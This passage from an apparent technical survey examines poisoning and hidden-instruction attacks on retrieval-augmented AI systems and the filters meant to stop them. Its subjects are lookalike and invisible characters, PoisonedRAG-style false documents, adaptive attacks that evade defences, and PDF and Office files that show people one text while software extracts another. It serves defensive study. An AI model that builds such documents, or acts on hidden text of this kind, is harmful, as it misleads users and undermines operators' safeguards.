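Later models are better at reading text that contains lookalike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a way to make exam questions that students can read and chatbots can't. Most popular models recognised many lookalikes and restored the original characters, so the method involves searching for lookalikes they miss. People could easily read one variant of the digit 7, but most popular models failed to recognise it. Numbers are probably harder for models to recover in general, because the rest of a sentence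 often reveals a damaged word but rarely a damaged number. An attacker who disguised a false dosage or price this way would therefore risk the model being unable to read it.

Text made up entirely of invisible characters is a harder case, because there is no visible word to guess. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether models follow instructions written this way. He used two published encoding schemes to hide an instruction in each of 30 trivia questions, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. He tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and graded 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliant if it gave the hidden answer and not the answer to the visible question.

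Compliance depended mostly on what help the model had:

| Conditions | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No hints and no tools | at most 1.1% |
| A tool for running Python code, no hints | 0% to 11% |
| The tool and instructions for decoding | up to 98–100% |

With the tool, models could write a short program to decode the characters. They also differed in which scheme they could decode. Given hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 complied in about 70% of cases under one scheme and almost never under the other, while Claude Opus 4 complied in 100% of cases under the second. A low compliance rate for one model and one scheme is therefore weak evidence about other models or schemes.

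Graves put the decoding instructions in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model. Someone who only plants documents can't edit that prompt, so the first two rows are the relevant ones for a poisoned document. Judging by those rows, invisible instructions are a poor method against a plain question-answering system but a more serious one against an assistant that can run code. All five models have since been superseded, so neither figure is a safe upper limit for newer ones.

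Graves's results don't apply to lookalikes, where the message stays visible and the model only has to see through a disguise.

### What normalisation repairs and what it damages

*Data interference* (2025), on errors in collections of text, explains the two kinds of equivalence behind Unicode's four normalisation forms. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, such as "é" stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalent characters share an abstract meaning but differ in appearance or behaviour, such as the wide Latin letters in East Asian typesetting and their ordinary versions. Two of the forms apply only canonical equivalence, and the other two apply both kinds.

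None of the four Unicode normalisation forms turns a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. An operator who relies only on normalisation therefore leaves the best-known lookalikes in place.

The compatibility forms also damage mathematical notation. They turn superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10⁵ becomes 105. They also erase the difference between a bold **v** for a vector and a plain v for its length if the author used Unicode's mathematical letters.

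An operator can deal with lookalikes by using the Unicode Consortium's tables of confusable characters. *Bad Characters* took its substitutions from these tables, so a filter that applied the tables in reverse should undo most of that attack. It would miss lookalikes that the tables don't list, and resemblance depends partly on the font. Boucher and colleagues called a complete mapping "a daunting task" because Unicode is so large.

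*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes lookalikes and zero-width spaces as easy to remove. Its code strips invisible characters and maps suspicious ones to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, or to another standard form. This is reasonable for a collection entirely in English, but in a multilingual one, a blanket mapping would turn the Russian word for litter, "сор", into the English word "cop". A more careful rule would map lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets. This would leave Russian text unchanged, but it would miss an English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes and would still alter some legitimate technical notation.

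Stripping all invisible characters is the simplest step and does little harm to English text. But Graves warns that it can break emoji made of several joined symbols and Indic scripts, which use joiners to control how letters combine. He recommends removing only the patterns that the encoding schemes produce. That protects legitimate writing, but a new scheme would get through until someone adds its pattern.

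Reordering marks need different treatment, because deleting them leaves the characters in their stored order. In one example from *Bad Characters*, a sentence displays the account number 1234 but stores it as 4321, and a translation system returned 4321. Deleting the marks would leave the wrong number in the text. The software has to work out the displayed order and rewrite the text to match it before deleting the marks. Rejecting every document that contains such marks would exclude some ordinary Arabic and Hebrew documents, especially those that quote English.

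Writers of code and technical documentation face a related cost when a filter removes strings that have a special meaning to software. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, studied the markers that separate the turns of a conversation in a chat model's input. Attackers can write these markers into a document to imitate a new turn, so some operators delete them. On ordinary tasks, deletion made no difference to accuracy, which stayed at 89.1%. The researchers then set 200 tasks in which the model had to copy, identify, count or redact the markers in a block of text:

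| Treatment of the markers | Accuracy on the 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| Deleting them | 2.2% |
| Replacing them with a placeholder | 23.0% |
| Replacing their letters with wide lookalikes | 24.1% |
| Keeping the text but preventing it from acting as a marker | 59.9% |

Few documents discuss such markers, so the average harm is small, but it could be large for a company whose collection consists of manuals for AI software.

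Rendering the text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition avoids most of these decisions. Boucher and colleagues tested this on 500 sentences for each type of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used lookalike characters. But recognition errors also lowered the quality of translations of unaltered text by 6.2% on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a reference translation. If an operator processes every document this way, these errors can also affect the many documents that contain no attack.

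### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan propose detecting disguised text instead of repairing it. Their test calculates the average number of characters per token and flags any text whose average falls below a threshold. It needs no extra model and adds almost no computation, since a system has to tokenise the text anyway.

One study disguised each of 19,816 English prompts in five ways: reversing it, replacing letters with similar-looking digits, shifting the alphabet and applying two computer encodings. The best threshold for each of the four tokenizers tested was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token. Accuracy ranged from 99.1% to 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer and the disguise.

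These error rates of 0.1% to 0.9% come from the same prompts used to set the thresholds, so the test would probably make somewhat more errors on new material. For any given tokenizer, the accuracy was identical for four of the five disguises, which suggests that the test caught practically all of those disguised prompts and that its errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If each comparison used equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts, the false alarm rate was about twice the error rate for those four disguises, or 0.4% to 1.2%. That would mean 400 to 1,200 false alarms in 100,000 similar texts.

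The larger gap is that the experiment disguised whole prompts, whereas an attacker may need to change only a few words. In the library example, the sentence with one altered letter averages 3.6 characters per token, above GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92, and would pass. The version with three altered letters averages 2.3 and would fail. Over a whole page, a few altered words would barely change the average. The experiment also included no Cyrillic lookalikes or invisible characters.

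Zychlinski and Kainan slide a window of about five tokens along the text and test each position. This can find a short disguised passage, but it also creates many more chances of a false alarm. A passage of 512 tokens has 508 such windows. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, over 99% of harmless passages would contain at least one. Real windows overlap, so the figure would be lower. But part numbers, chemical formulas and source code all contain runs of short tokens, and English prompts are a poor guide to how often these would cause false alarms in a technical collection.

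The test also works badly on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text averages far fewer characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest adding GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks most characters in those scripts into several pieces, so the operator can detect text that isn't in the Latin alphabet and exempt it from the threshold. But this doesn't show whether the text has been disguised, and they did not test disguised text in those scripts. An operator with Chinese or Arabic documents therefore has to choose between many false alarms and no check of this kind.

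### Giving the filter and the model the same text

Even good normalisation can help the attacker if it runs after the filter. A disguised phrase can get past the filter, and the indexing software then restores the plain wording for the retriever and the model. The attacker thus evades the filter without the loss in retrieval seen with Elasticsearch.

Cleaning only the filter's copy and indexing the original is no safer, because an instruction in invisible characters still reaches the model. For an assistant with a code tool, the relevant range is then Graves's 0% to 11%.

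Normalisation should run once, straight after the parser. The filter, splitter, embedding model and language model should all use its output. Users' queries need the same normalisation. In *Boosting Big Brother*, even a query altered in exactly the same way as a page almost never found that page, apparently because Elasticsearch ignored zero-width spaces in queries but not in indexed pages.

The order of steps matters too, because a later step can create characters that an earlier one would have changed. A simple check is to run the whole procedure N twice on a document d and confirm that N(N(d)) = N(d).

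When the filter and the model share the same normalised text, any damage from normalisation reaches the answers. If a manual gives a limit of 10⁵ and normalisation turns it into 105, the chatbot will repeat the wrong number. One solution is to normalise the shared text only mildly and make a second, heavily normalised copy for the filter. The filter checks both and blocks the document if either looks malicious. The second copy may cause extra false alarms, particularly for Russian or mathematical texts, but it can't corrupt an answer because the model never receives it.

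Neither copy helps against a document that evades the filter with ordinary letters, spaces and headings, because normalisation has nothing to undo there.

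## Filters against poisoned knowledge bases, 2024 to 2026

PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, uses ordinary English sentences with no disguised characters.

### How PoisonedRAG builds a document

A PoisonedRAG document has two parts, one that asserts the false answer and one that gets the document retrieved. The attacker creates the assertion first by asking a language model such as GPT-4 for about 30 words that support the false answer. In one example, the text reports that Tim Cook, known for running Apple, has become chief executive of OpenAI. The attacker then gives the text and the question to a language model and requests another text if the model doesn't produce the false answer. On average, the attacker needed fewer than three attempts.

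In the black-box version, the retrieval part is a copy of the target question, because no other text is more similar to it. In the white-box version, a program starts with the question and swaps words to bring the document's vector closer to the question's.

Zou and colleagues planted five documents for each of 100 questions in each of three public collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box version of the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. The retriever returned five texts per question, and between 89% and 100% of them were poisoned, so the model received almost no correct evidence.

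They also tested each part separately. Documents that contained only the question always reached the prompt but succeeded at most 6% of the time. Documents that contained only the false assertion succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions, 57% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. An attacker who drops the copied question to get past a word rule would therefore succeed less often on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but not on HotpotQA.

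### Four early defences

Zou and colleagues tested four defences against their own attack. The table shows the black-box attack success rate under two of them.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| Removing duplicates | 97% | 99% | 91% |

One test of paraphrasing used GPT-4 to reword each question five ways before retrieval, so that it no longer matched the copy of the question in the poisoned documents. But the retriever compares meanings, which rewording barely changes, and on HotpotQA it still returned only poisoned texts.

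Removing duplicates made no difference because GPT-4 had written each document separately.

Retrieving more texts helped most. With 50 texts per question instead of five, about 10% of the retrieved texts were poisoned, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for so small a share of poisoned texts. The defence also makes every prompt much longer, and an attacker can respond by planting more documents.

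The fourth defence, a perplexity filter, did worse than guessing. Mohanty and colleagues report an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. The AUC is the probability that the filter scores a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. These low values mean the poisoned texts were usually more fluent than the clean ones. An operator could reverse the rule and block unusually fluent text, which would raise the MS-MARCO AUC to 0.88, but that would also block well-edited documents and text employees had drafted with a chatbot.

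Zou and colleagues name OpenAI's cl100k_base as the model that calculated perplexity, but it is a tokenizer and assigns no probabilities, so the perplexity results need some caution. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) groups PoisonedRAG with attacks whose perplexity exceeds 150, compared with an average of about 28 for clean text. Even if a perplexity filter catches some PoisonedRAG documents, an attacker can write documents that stay below its threshold. Qian's attack rejects any wording with a perplexity above 50, which is close to the 95th percentile for clean texts, and its documents averaged 32.4.

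### One document instead of five

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants one document per question instead of five. Five documents take more work to plant, and they resemble each other. Mohanty and colleagues list CorruptRAG's published success rates on the same three collections as 86% to 98%.

Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. When Qian reran PoisonedRAG with one document per question, its success rate on Natural Questions was 48.2%. Qian used a smaller collection and a different answering model. Qian also had GPT-4 judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, whereas the original study mainly checked whether the false answer appeared anywhere in the response.

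A filter that looks for groups of similar documents cannot detect an attack that plants only one. But a single planted document has to outweigh several correct ones, and one filter exploits this requirement to counter the attack.

### Attention to one passage

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) reason that one false passage can outweigh nine correct ones only if it has an unusually strong influence on the answer. They estimate this influence from attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They treat the weights as a useful indicator that takes little compute, and don't claim that they measure cause and effect.

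For each retrieved passage z, the filter adds up the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens. It can count all the passage's tokens or only the five or ten with the highest weights. It then converts the total A(z) to a percentage share:

share(z) = 100 · A(z) / Σᵢ A(zᵢ).

The filter removes the passage with the largest share if the variance of the shares exceeds the study's threshold of 26.2. In an invented example, nine of ten passages have a share of 9% each and the tenth has 19%. The variance is 9, so the filter removes nothing. If nine have 8% each and the tenth has 28%, the variance is 36, and the filter removes the tenth.

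The main tests used ten passages, mostly from Google Search, one of which was poisoned. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded 5% to 30% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. When the filter counted all tokens, the attack succeeded 2% to 13% of the time. CorruptRAG was sometimes harder to stop. On one set of questions about recent news, it misled Llama 2 in 63% of cases without the filter, 39% with it, and 15% when the filter counted only the top five tokens.

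The filter also removed a passage from 24% of clean retrievals on average, and from 36% in the worst cases. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because the other nine passages usually contain the answer too, and accuracy on clean retrievals fell by only 4% to 6% on average. Their method assumes that at least two retrieved passages support the correct answer. If a staff handbook states a rule in only one place, the passage with that rule would attract most of the attention because it contains the answer, and the filter might remove it.

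An attacker has little direct control over attention, because the words that name the false answer attract it and the attack needs those words. Headings, repetition or the position of the claim in the passage may still affect the attention weights. The filter needs a question and a draft answer, so it can't screen documents before they enter the index.

### Perplexity in two halves

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tried to rescue perplexity by measuring it separately in each half of a text. Their filter, RAGuard, retrieves 15 texts instead of five, discards suspicious ones and gives the model the best five that remain. It computes

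PD = f(first half) − f(second half) and PM = max[f(first half), f(second half)],

where f is the logarithm of perplexity. A stitched-together document may read smoothly in one half and awkwardly in the other, which makes PD unusually high or low. If both halves are awkward, PD may look normal but PM will be high. A third test rejects texts that are suspiciously similar to the question. The thresholds come from 1,000 random texts in the collection, so the operator needs no examples of attacks.

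Against PoisonedRAG, RAGuard missed 3.8% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS-MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. It wrongly flagged 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9% of the clean ones. A filter using the perplexity of the whole text missed at least 41% of the poisoned texts and flagged at least 40% of the clean ones.

There is reason to doubt RAGuard's false positive rates. The similarity test, as the paper describes it, rejects a retrieved text if it is closer to the question than 97.5% of 1,000 random texts. But the retriever picks the 15 closest matches out of millions, so almost every text it returns would fail the test, clean or poisoned. The experiments presumably used some other comparison.

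The second problem appears in the results for partial versions of the filter. The full filter rejects a text that fails any of its three tests, so dropping a test cannot add false positives. Yet when Cheng and colleagues dropped the PM test, the false positive rate was between 40% and 46%, far above the full filter's. An operator should therefore measure false positives on its own documents before relying on the published rates.

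An attacker can probably change PD without changing the document's message, because PD depends on which sentences fall in which half. Adding a heading or reordering paragraphs can alter it. Reordering also does little harm to the attack. When Zou and colleagues moved the copied question from the beginning of each black-box document to the end, success rates changed by no more than three percentage points. PM and the similarity score depend more on wording, but dropping the copied question would usually lower the similarity score.

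### Groups of similar documents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, screen the whole collection before anyone asks a question. An attacker who plants five documents to support one false answer will tend to produce five similar documents, while legitimate texts are usually more varied. Their method has three steps:

1. It links each document to the ten others with the most similar vectors.
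2. It deletes every link whose similarity is not above μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the links.
3. It flags any group of at least three documents that are all linked to each other.

Across six collections, CleanBase missed an average of 5.7% of black-box PoisonedRAG documents and 34.2% of white-box ones. On Natural Questions, the white-box miss rate was 72.6%. CleanBase missed more white-box documents because the white-box program optimises each one separately, which makes them less alike. DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, missed 98.4% of the black-box documents because they contain no instructions. On HotpotQA, removing the documents that CleanBase flagged cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 6%.

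CleanBase's false positive rate averaged about 2%, which means many wrongly flagged documents in a large collection. On Natural Questions, it flagged 1.8% of the 2.68 million clean documents, or about 48,000. It also caught about 450 of the 500 documents the attacker had planted, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents was malicious, and there were too many to review by hand. Jin and colleagues reply that losing the clean documents hardly affects the answers, because others repeat the same information. That is plausible for Wikipedia, but a company's collection may contain dozens of contracts or product sheets based on the same template, each with its own prices and dates, and CleanBase could flag them as a group.

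TrustRAG, an earlier defence, looks for clusters among the retrieved texts instead of the whole collection. It also uses the language model to identify texts that conflict with what the model learned in training. When Cheng and colleagues tested it without any attack, it flagged 21% to 47% of clean texts. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't answer from memory. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy without an attack fell from 29% to 6%. On older benchmarks, a model may answer correctly from its training even after a filter removes the evidence, which makes aggressive filters look less harmful than they are. NeoQA is the more relevant test because companies use RAG largely for information that wasn't in the model's training data.

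An attacker can defeat CleanBase by planting only one or two documents per question, since a group needs three. Giving each document a different heading and standard text should also move their vectors apart, but how far depends on the embedding model.

### What the adaptive tests changed

Choudhary and colleagues ran the most demanding adaptive test of the three. They gave the attacker full access to the model and to the other retrieved passages. Two search programs then edited the poisoned passage to minimise

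L₁ + 0.1 · L₂,

where L₁ measures how far the model is from giving the false answer and L₂ is the variance that the filter checks. One program, GCG, swaps individual tokens, and the other, AutoDAN, rewrites the text more fluently. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at best. Each setting used only 20 questions, so 35% is seven successes. The search took up to five hours per question.

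Cheng and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on RAGuard. Depending on the collection, the filter missed 4.3% to 7.7% of the new poisoned texts that GPT-4 produced and 0.8% to 2.3% of the texts that people rewrote by hand. It had missed 3.2% to 7.7% of the original PoisonedRAG texts, so the adaptive attacks were no better at evading it. This is because the GPT-4 prompt only called for texts that lead other models to the wanted answer. It didn't mention perplexity, the two halves or the similarity limit, which an attacker who knew how RAGuard works would have targeted.

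Jin and colleagues tested attackers who planted fewer documents or made them less similar. Some of these attacks largely evaded CleanBase, but the changes also lowered their success rates. This is a reasonable test because it targets the property that the filter measures. CorruptRAG's published results suggest that this drop may be small for an attack designed around a single document.

The adaptive tests of RAGuard and the attention filter changed the wording but not the layout, formatting or encoding, so they don't show how either filter would respond to a moved paragraph or an added title. Researchers in this field tend to assume that a stronger attack means better-optimised text, so they build search programs and hire people to rewrite it.

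### Where surface form ends

CamoDocs, an attack by Jung and colleagues, is close to the boundary between changing a document's surface form and changing its content. It responds to a weakness of earlier attacks, which copy the target question. A simple check for text that closely matches the question kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a direct-instruction attack below 12%.

CamoDocs builds poisoned documents without copying the question. A language model writes two sets of drafts on the question's subject, one accurate and one supporting the false answer, and the attacker cuts both into pieces. A program replaces words in the accurate pieces to push the documents' vectors apart, keeping only replacements that still read fairly naturally. The attacker then joins each accurate piece to a false one, which stays exactly as the model wrote it.

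With ten such documents per HotpotQA question, the attack succeeded an average of 62% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5 across seven defences. Both are small commercial models, but much newer than those in the PoisonedRAG study.

Moving the false paragraph to the end of a page changes only surface form, because careful readers would still draw the same claims from it. Removing a copied question also changes only surface form, because a question asserts nothing. CamoDocs changes content, even though it keeps the false claim word for word, because readers also learn what the accurate pieces of the document say. The words it replaces may further change what they learn.

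CamoDocs changes a document's length, wording and vector together, so a defender can't tell from its success which of them the filter depended on. A splitter could separate the false piece from its camouflage, as it could with innocuous padding.

### Whether such filters are worth running

The main argument for these filters is that they require little computation. Comparing each document with the question is a simple string operation, and it stops several published attacks almost completely. CleanBase runs once, before deployment, so it doesn't make users wait longer. Filters can also complement each other. Choudhary and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate to 1.2% by combining their filter with a method that answers from each passage separately and builds the final answer from recurring keywords.

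Filters also make attacks harder to carry out. Creating a black-box PoisonedRAG document takes two or three requests to GPT-4, while evading the attention filter took hours of computing time for each question and access that few outsiders would have.

The argument against these filters is that a false statement can look the same as a true one. One test question was how many of the six central towers planned for Barcelona's Sagrada Família were complete. The correct answer was five, but the poisoned passage gave three. Changing that digit would make the passage true while leaving its layout the same and its perplexity and vector almost unchanged.

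The attention filter would respond to the digit, but only because the other passages disagree with it, so it would respond to a correct update in the same way. If a company changes its refund period and nine old pages still give the previous one, the filter may delete the new page, which is the only correct one. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that even an equal split between true and false evidence can't be resolved without an outside source of truth.

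The cost argument also depends on the attacker having to optimise wording. Mohanty and colleagues got all 500 of their poisoned documents past their own ingest filter by changing only the formatting, without access to the retriever.

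## Files that show people one text and give software another, 2025 to 2026

Filters such as RAGuard and CleanBase work on text that a parser has extracted from a file, but a person who approves the file usually looks at the rendered page. PDF Mirage showed in 2017 that doctored fonts could make the extracted text and the rendered page differ. Researchers have since found many other ways to do this, some of which leave every word on the page visible.

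### The two paths of a PDF

A PDF page consists of drawing instructions. Each one puts character codes at a position in a particular font. To display the page, a viewer draws the font's shape, or glyph, for each code. This doesn't require any information about which letter the glyph represents.

Text extraction needs exactly that information and gets it in another way. Liu and Ming describe three places where an extractor can look:

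1. The font may include a table that assigns a letter to each code.
2. If there is no table, the extractor infers the letters from the names of the glyphs.
3. If the names are missing too, it treats each code as a Unicode number.

Programs handle missing or ambiguous entries differently, so two programs can extract different text from the same file. An author can also attach replacement text to part of a page, which some extractors return instead of the text shown there.

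These features have legitimate uses. The tables let people search text in fonts with unusual codes, and replacement text helps screen readers. But ISO 32000, the standard that defines PDF, doesn't require the extracted text to match the drawn page. The two paths were separated before people gave PDFs to language models.

### Web pages and Word files

A web page contains text and style rules that can hide, shrink or move any part of it. A browser applies these rules, but a parser that reads only the text returns hidden and visible parts alike. A page's source can also contain comments, which browsers never display. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, cites research in which such comments remained in the raw text supplied to a model. A parser can easily discard comments, but it has to process the style rules much as a browser does to work out which text they hide.

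A Word file in DOCX format is a compressed archive that stores the main text in one part and headers, footers and footnotes in others. Formatting properties determine whether Word displays a piece of text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* reports that all six extractors tested on Word files missed some visible text and returned some hidden text. Two popular extractors, python-docx and unstructured, each dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers and text boxes.

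All six also joined neighbouring fragments of a word without a break. This is usually correct, because Word often splits a word internally during editing. But if a hidden "un" comes just before a visible "authorized", an extractor that includes hidden text returns "unauthorized", the opposite of what a reader sees.

In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, mostly from government sources, 7% contained hidden text, so an operator can't simply reject every file that has it.

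### From the document loader to the answer

*Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (2024) describes an early test on a complete RAG application. The researchers hid attack sequences in 30 documents, and the sequences in 26 of them reached the language model (12 of 14 PDFs, nine of ten Markdown files and five of six web pages). The researchers suggest that the application may have decoded some of the others incorrectly. The sample is small, and reaching the model is a weaker result than changing its answer.

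In a larger study, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (July 2025), Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues tested 19 techniques on PDF, DOCX and HTML files with five document loaders, the components that import files into a RAG system. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026), a study of Office documents, reports that six of the techniques apply to Word files.

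The techniques fall into two groups. Content injection adds text that a person can't see, for example by making it transparent. Content obfuscation keeps text readable to a person but disrupts the version that software receives. Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code for the study, lists lookalike letters, invisible characters, added accents and reordering marks among the obfuscation methods.

An average over both groups is hard to apply to a poisoned document. An attacker who wants the model to repeat a false claim needs the software to read that claim correctly, so injection is useful and heavy obfuscation makes the attack harder. Obfuscation is more useful for keeping a true statement out of the answers. The average also weights every scenario equally, regardless of how many operators use that loader or file format.

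Castagnaro and colleagues then tried the attacks on six complete RAG systems. Some were pipelines whose internals they knew, and others were commercial services they could test only from outside, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. They reported high success rates, so at least some of the attacks worked on complete systems and not only on the loader.

### How Liu and Ming found 25 gaps

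Liu and Ming systematically searched the PDF format for "extraction gaps", repeatable differences between the page and the extracted text. They call a file that exploits one a split-view PDF. They started with the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables listing the objects a PDF can contain and their possible values. They then used a language model to suggest places in the tables where two reasonable programs might behave differently.

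They treated these proposals only as guesses and tested them by running files through several open-source PDF programs:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Groups of test files | 532 |
| Groups where programs produced different images or text | 154 |
| Groups where the extracted text differed | 72 |
| Distinct, confirmed gaps | 25 |

Most of the reduction in the last step came from merging groups that had the same cause. They confirmed a gap only if the page looked the same each time, the extracted text differed from it, and a single mechanism explained the difference. They found no close precedent in earlier research for 14 of the 25 gaps. They don't claim the list is complete, and a search that began with different guesses might have found others.

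The test files were minimal, so Liu and Ming also added 14 of the gaps to an existing PDF. Its first page looked the same, and each planted marker appeared in the output of at least one of six common text extractors.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Eleven of the 25 gaps use hidden text, which is in the file but can't be seen on the page because it is transparent, too small to read, beyond the page edge, behind another object or on a layer that is switched off. Extractors often return it anyway, as with the white link in the AWS example. All ten PDF viewers and libraries that Liu and Ming tested for both drawing and extraction returned fully transparent text.

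Three gaps let a file show one word on the page while the font's letter table or the replacement text contains another. In one of Liu and Ming's examples, a reader sees "SAFE" and the software receives "FRAUD". Many programs use the letter table, and a false one misled seven of the ten viewers and libraries and all six text extractors. Replacement text misled only five of the viewers and libraries and none of the extractors, because the others ignored it.

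Three more gaps change the reading order. A PDF can store pieces of text in any order, since each piece has its own position on the page. If a table has two columns, people read across each row, but an extractor that follows the stored order may read all of the first column before the second. In a price list, the prices would then come after all the products instead of beside them. Slides have the same weakness. In an example from *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a slide reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", and some extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor", which has the same words but puts the obligation on the other party.

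The remaining eight gaps involve font decoding. A viewer can still draw the page correctly, but the font's description is unusual or incomplete, so the extractor uses fallback rules to infer which letters the glyphs represent. The software may receive the right characters in the wrong order, Chinese characters in place of English ones, or nothing at all. The fallback rules limit what the false text can be, which gives an attacker less control and makes these gaps poorly suited to planting a persuasive paragraph. However, one wrong digit in a reference number could be enough to mislead someone.

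A filter that deletes hidden text has nothing to delete in these last three families, which account for 14 of the 25 gaps.

Spreadsheets can also mislead software without hidden text. A cell may store 1,000,000 but display $1,000 because its format shows amounts in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* returned the stored number. Accountants routinely use such formats, and 7% of 917 real spreadsheets contained one that changed the displayed value. The extracted number matches the stored data, so comparing the two reveals no error.

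### Sixteen programs and seven services

Liu and Ming tested the gaps on 16 PDF programs. Ten, including the commercial readers Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and PDF Expert, can draw pages and extract text. The other six extract text for use by other software, such as a RAG system. For the first ten, Liu and Ming compared each program's extracted text with the page as that program drew it, so differences in how viewers draw a page could not explain a mismatch.

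Every gap affected at least one program. Acrobat had the fewest gaps, nine, partly because its text export failed on several of the font-decoding files, which Liu and Ming counted as errors rather than mismatches. PDFium, an open-source library, had the most, with 22. The six text extractors ranged from ten for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF.

Liu and Ming then tested whether the false text changed a model's output. Each one-page test document contained a hidden false claim or answer, and they kept a document only if this text was invisible in all ten drawing programs. In one task, the model had to summarise a short news article, and the attack succeeded if the summary repeated the false claim. In the other, the model had to give a short answer from the document, and the attack succeeded if it returned the false answer. A response that only warned about hidden text did not count as a success.

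In March 2026, they sent these documents to seven commercial services through their official APIs. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12 of the gaps. Gemini 3 had the lowest total and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 21. Only 11 gaps use hidden text, so every service was vulnerable to at least one that does not.

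A gap counted if the attack succeeded in at least one of ten calls. A stricter criterion would have changed little, because in 161 of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service where the attack ever succeeded, it did so in at least eight of ten calls.

As a control, Liu and Ming removed the mismatch from every document without changing the visible text or the prompt. They ran 36 such documents five times on each of the seven services, for a total of 1,260 runs. None produced the false claim or answer, which is strong evidence that the mismatch, rather than hallucination, caused the successes.

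The totals count a garbled code the same as a false paragraph the attacker chose. They also leave out the effects of splitting and retrieval, because Liu and Ming uploaded each file directly.

### The software that reads the file

The same model can be vulnerable to different gaps depending on how it receives the file. The table shows how many of the 25 gaps worked by each route:

| Model | Official API | Web chat | Another cloud provider |
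|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | not tested |

Kimi K2.6 and Qwen each had 17 gaps through the API and three or four fewer in web chat, though Qwen's web chat used a different model.

None of the one-page attacks worked in Gemini's web chat, apparently because it read short files as images. When Liu and Ming added harmless pages before the attack page, the attacks still failed at 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages 21 gaps worked, far more than through the API. They suspect that the service switched to text extraction to save money. It did not notify users of the change.

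Comparisons between models from the same company support the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in capability, yet all were vulnerable to the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.5 had three fewer gaps than GPT-5.4. The three missing gaps involved tiny, flattened or off-page text, and they were among the four that disappeared when GPT-5.4 ran on Azure. This suggests a change to the file-reading software rather than better judgment by the model.

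Running a model on one's own computer doesn't solve the problem either. Two applications for doing this, Ollama and LM Studio, passed the false text to the model for 16 and 17 gaps respectively. Liu and Ming checked only what text reached the model in these two applications, not how the model answered.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* provides the most direct evidence, from a controlled experiment. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 received the text that one extractor produced from four misleading Office files. All three models gave the false answer in all ten trials for each file. When they received text from clean versions of the files, every answer was correct. Opus checked the inflated spreadsheet total against the individual amounts, but the extractor had also returned those without their display format, so the sum appeared to be right.

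A model can detect a mismatch between the text it receives and the text people see only if it has another view of the file. This matters more now that assistants can choose their own tools. In tests from October 2026, the Office attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. They misled Google's Gemini assistant in 100% of trials and its coding agent Antigravity in 22%. The two coding agents often unpacked the file and examined its parts.

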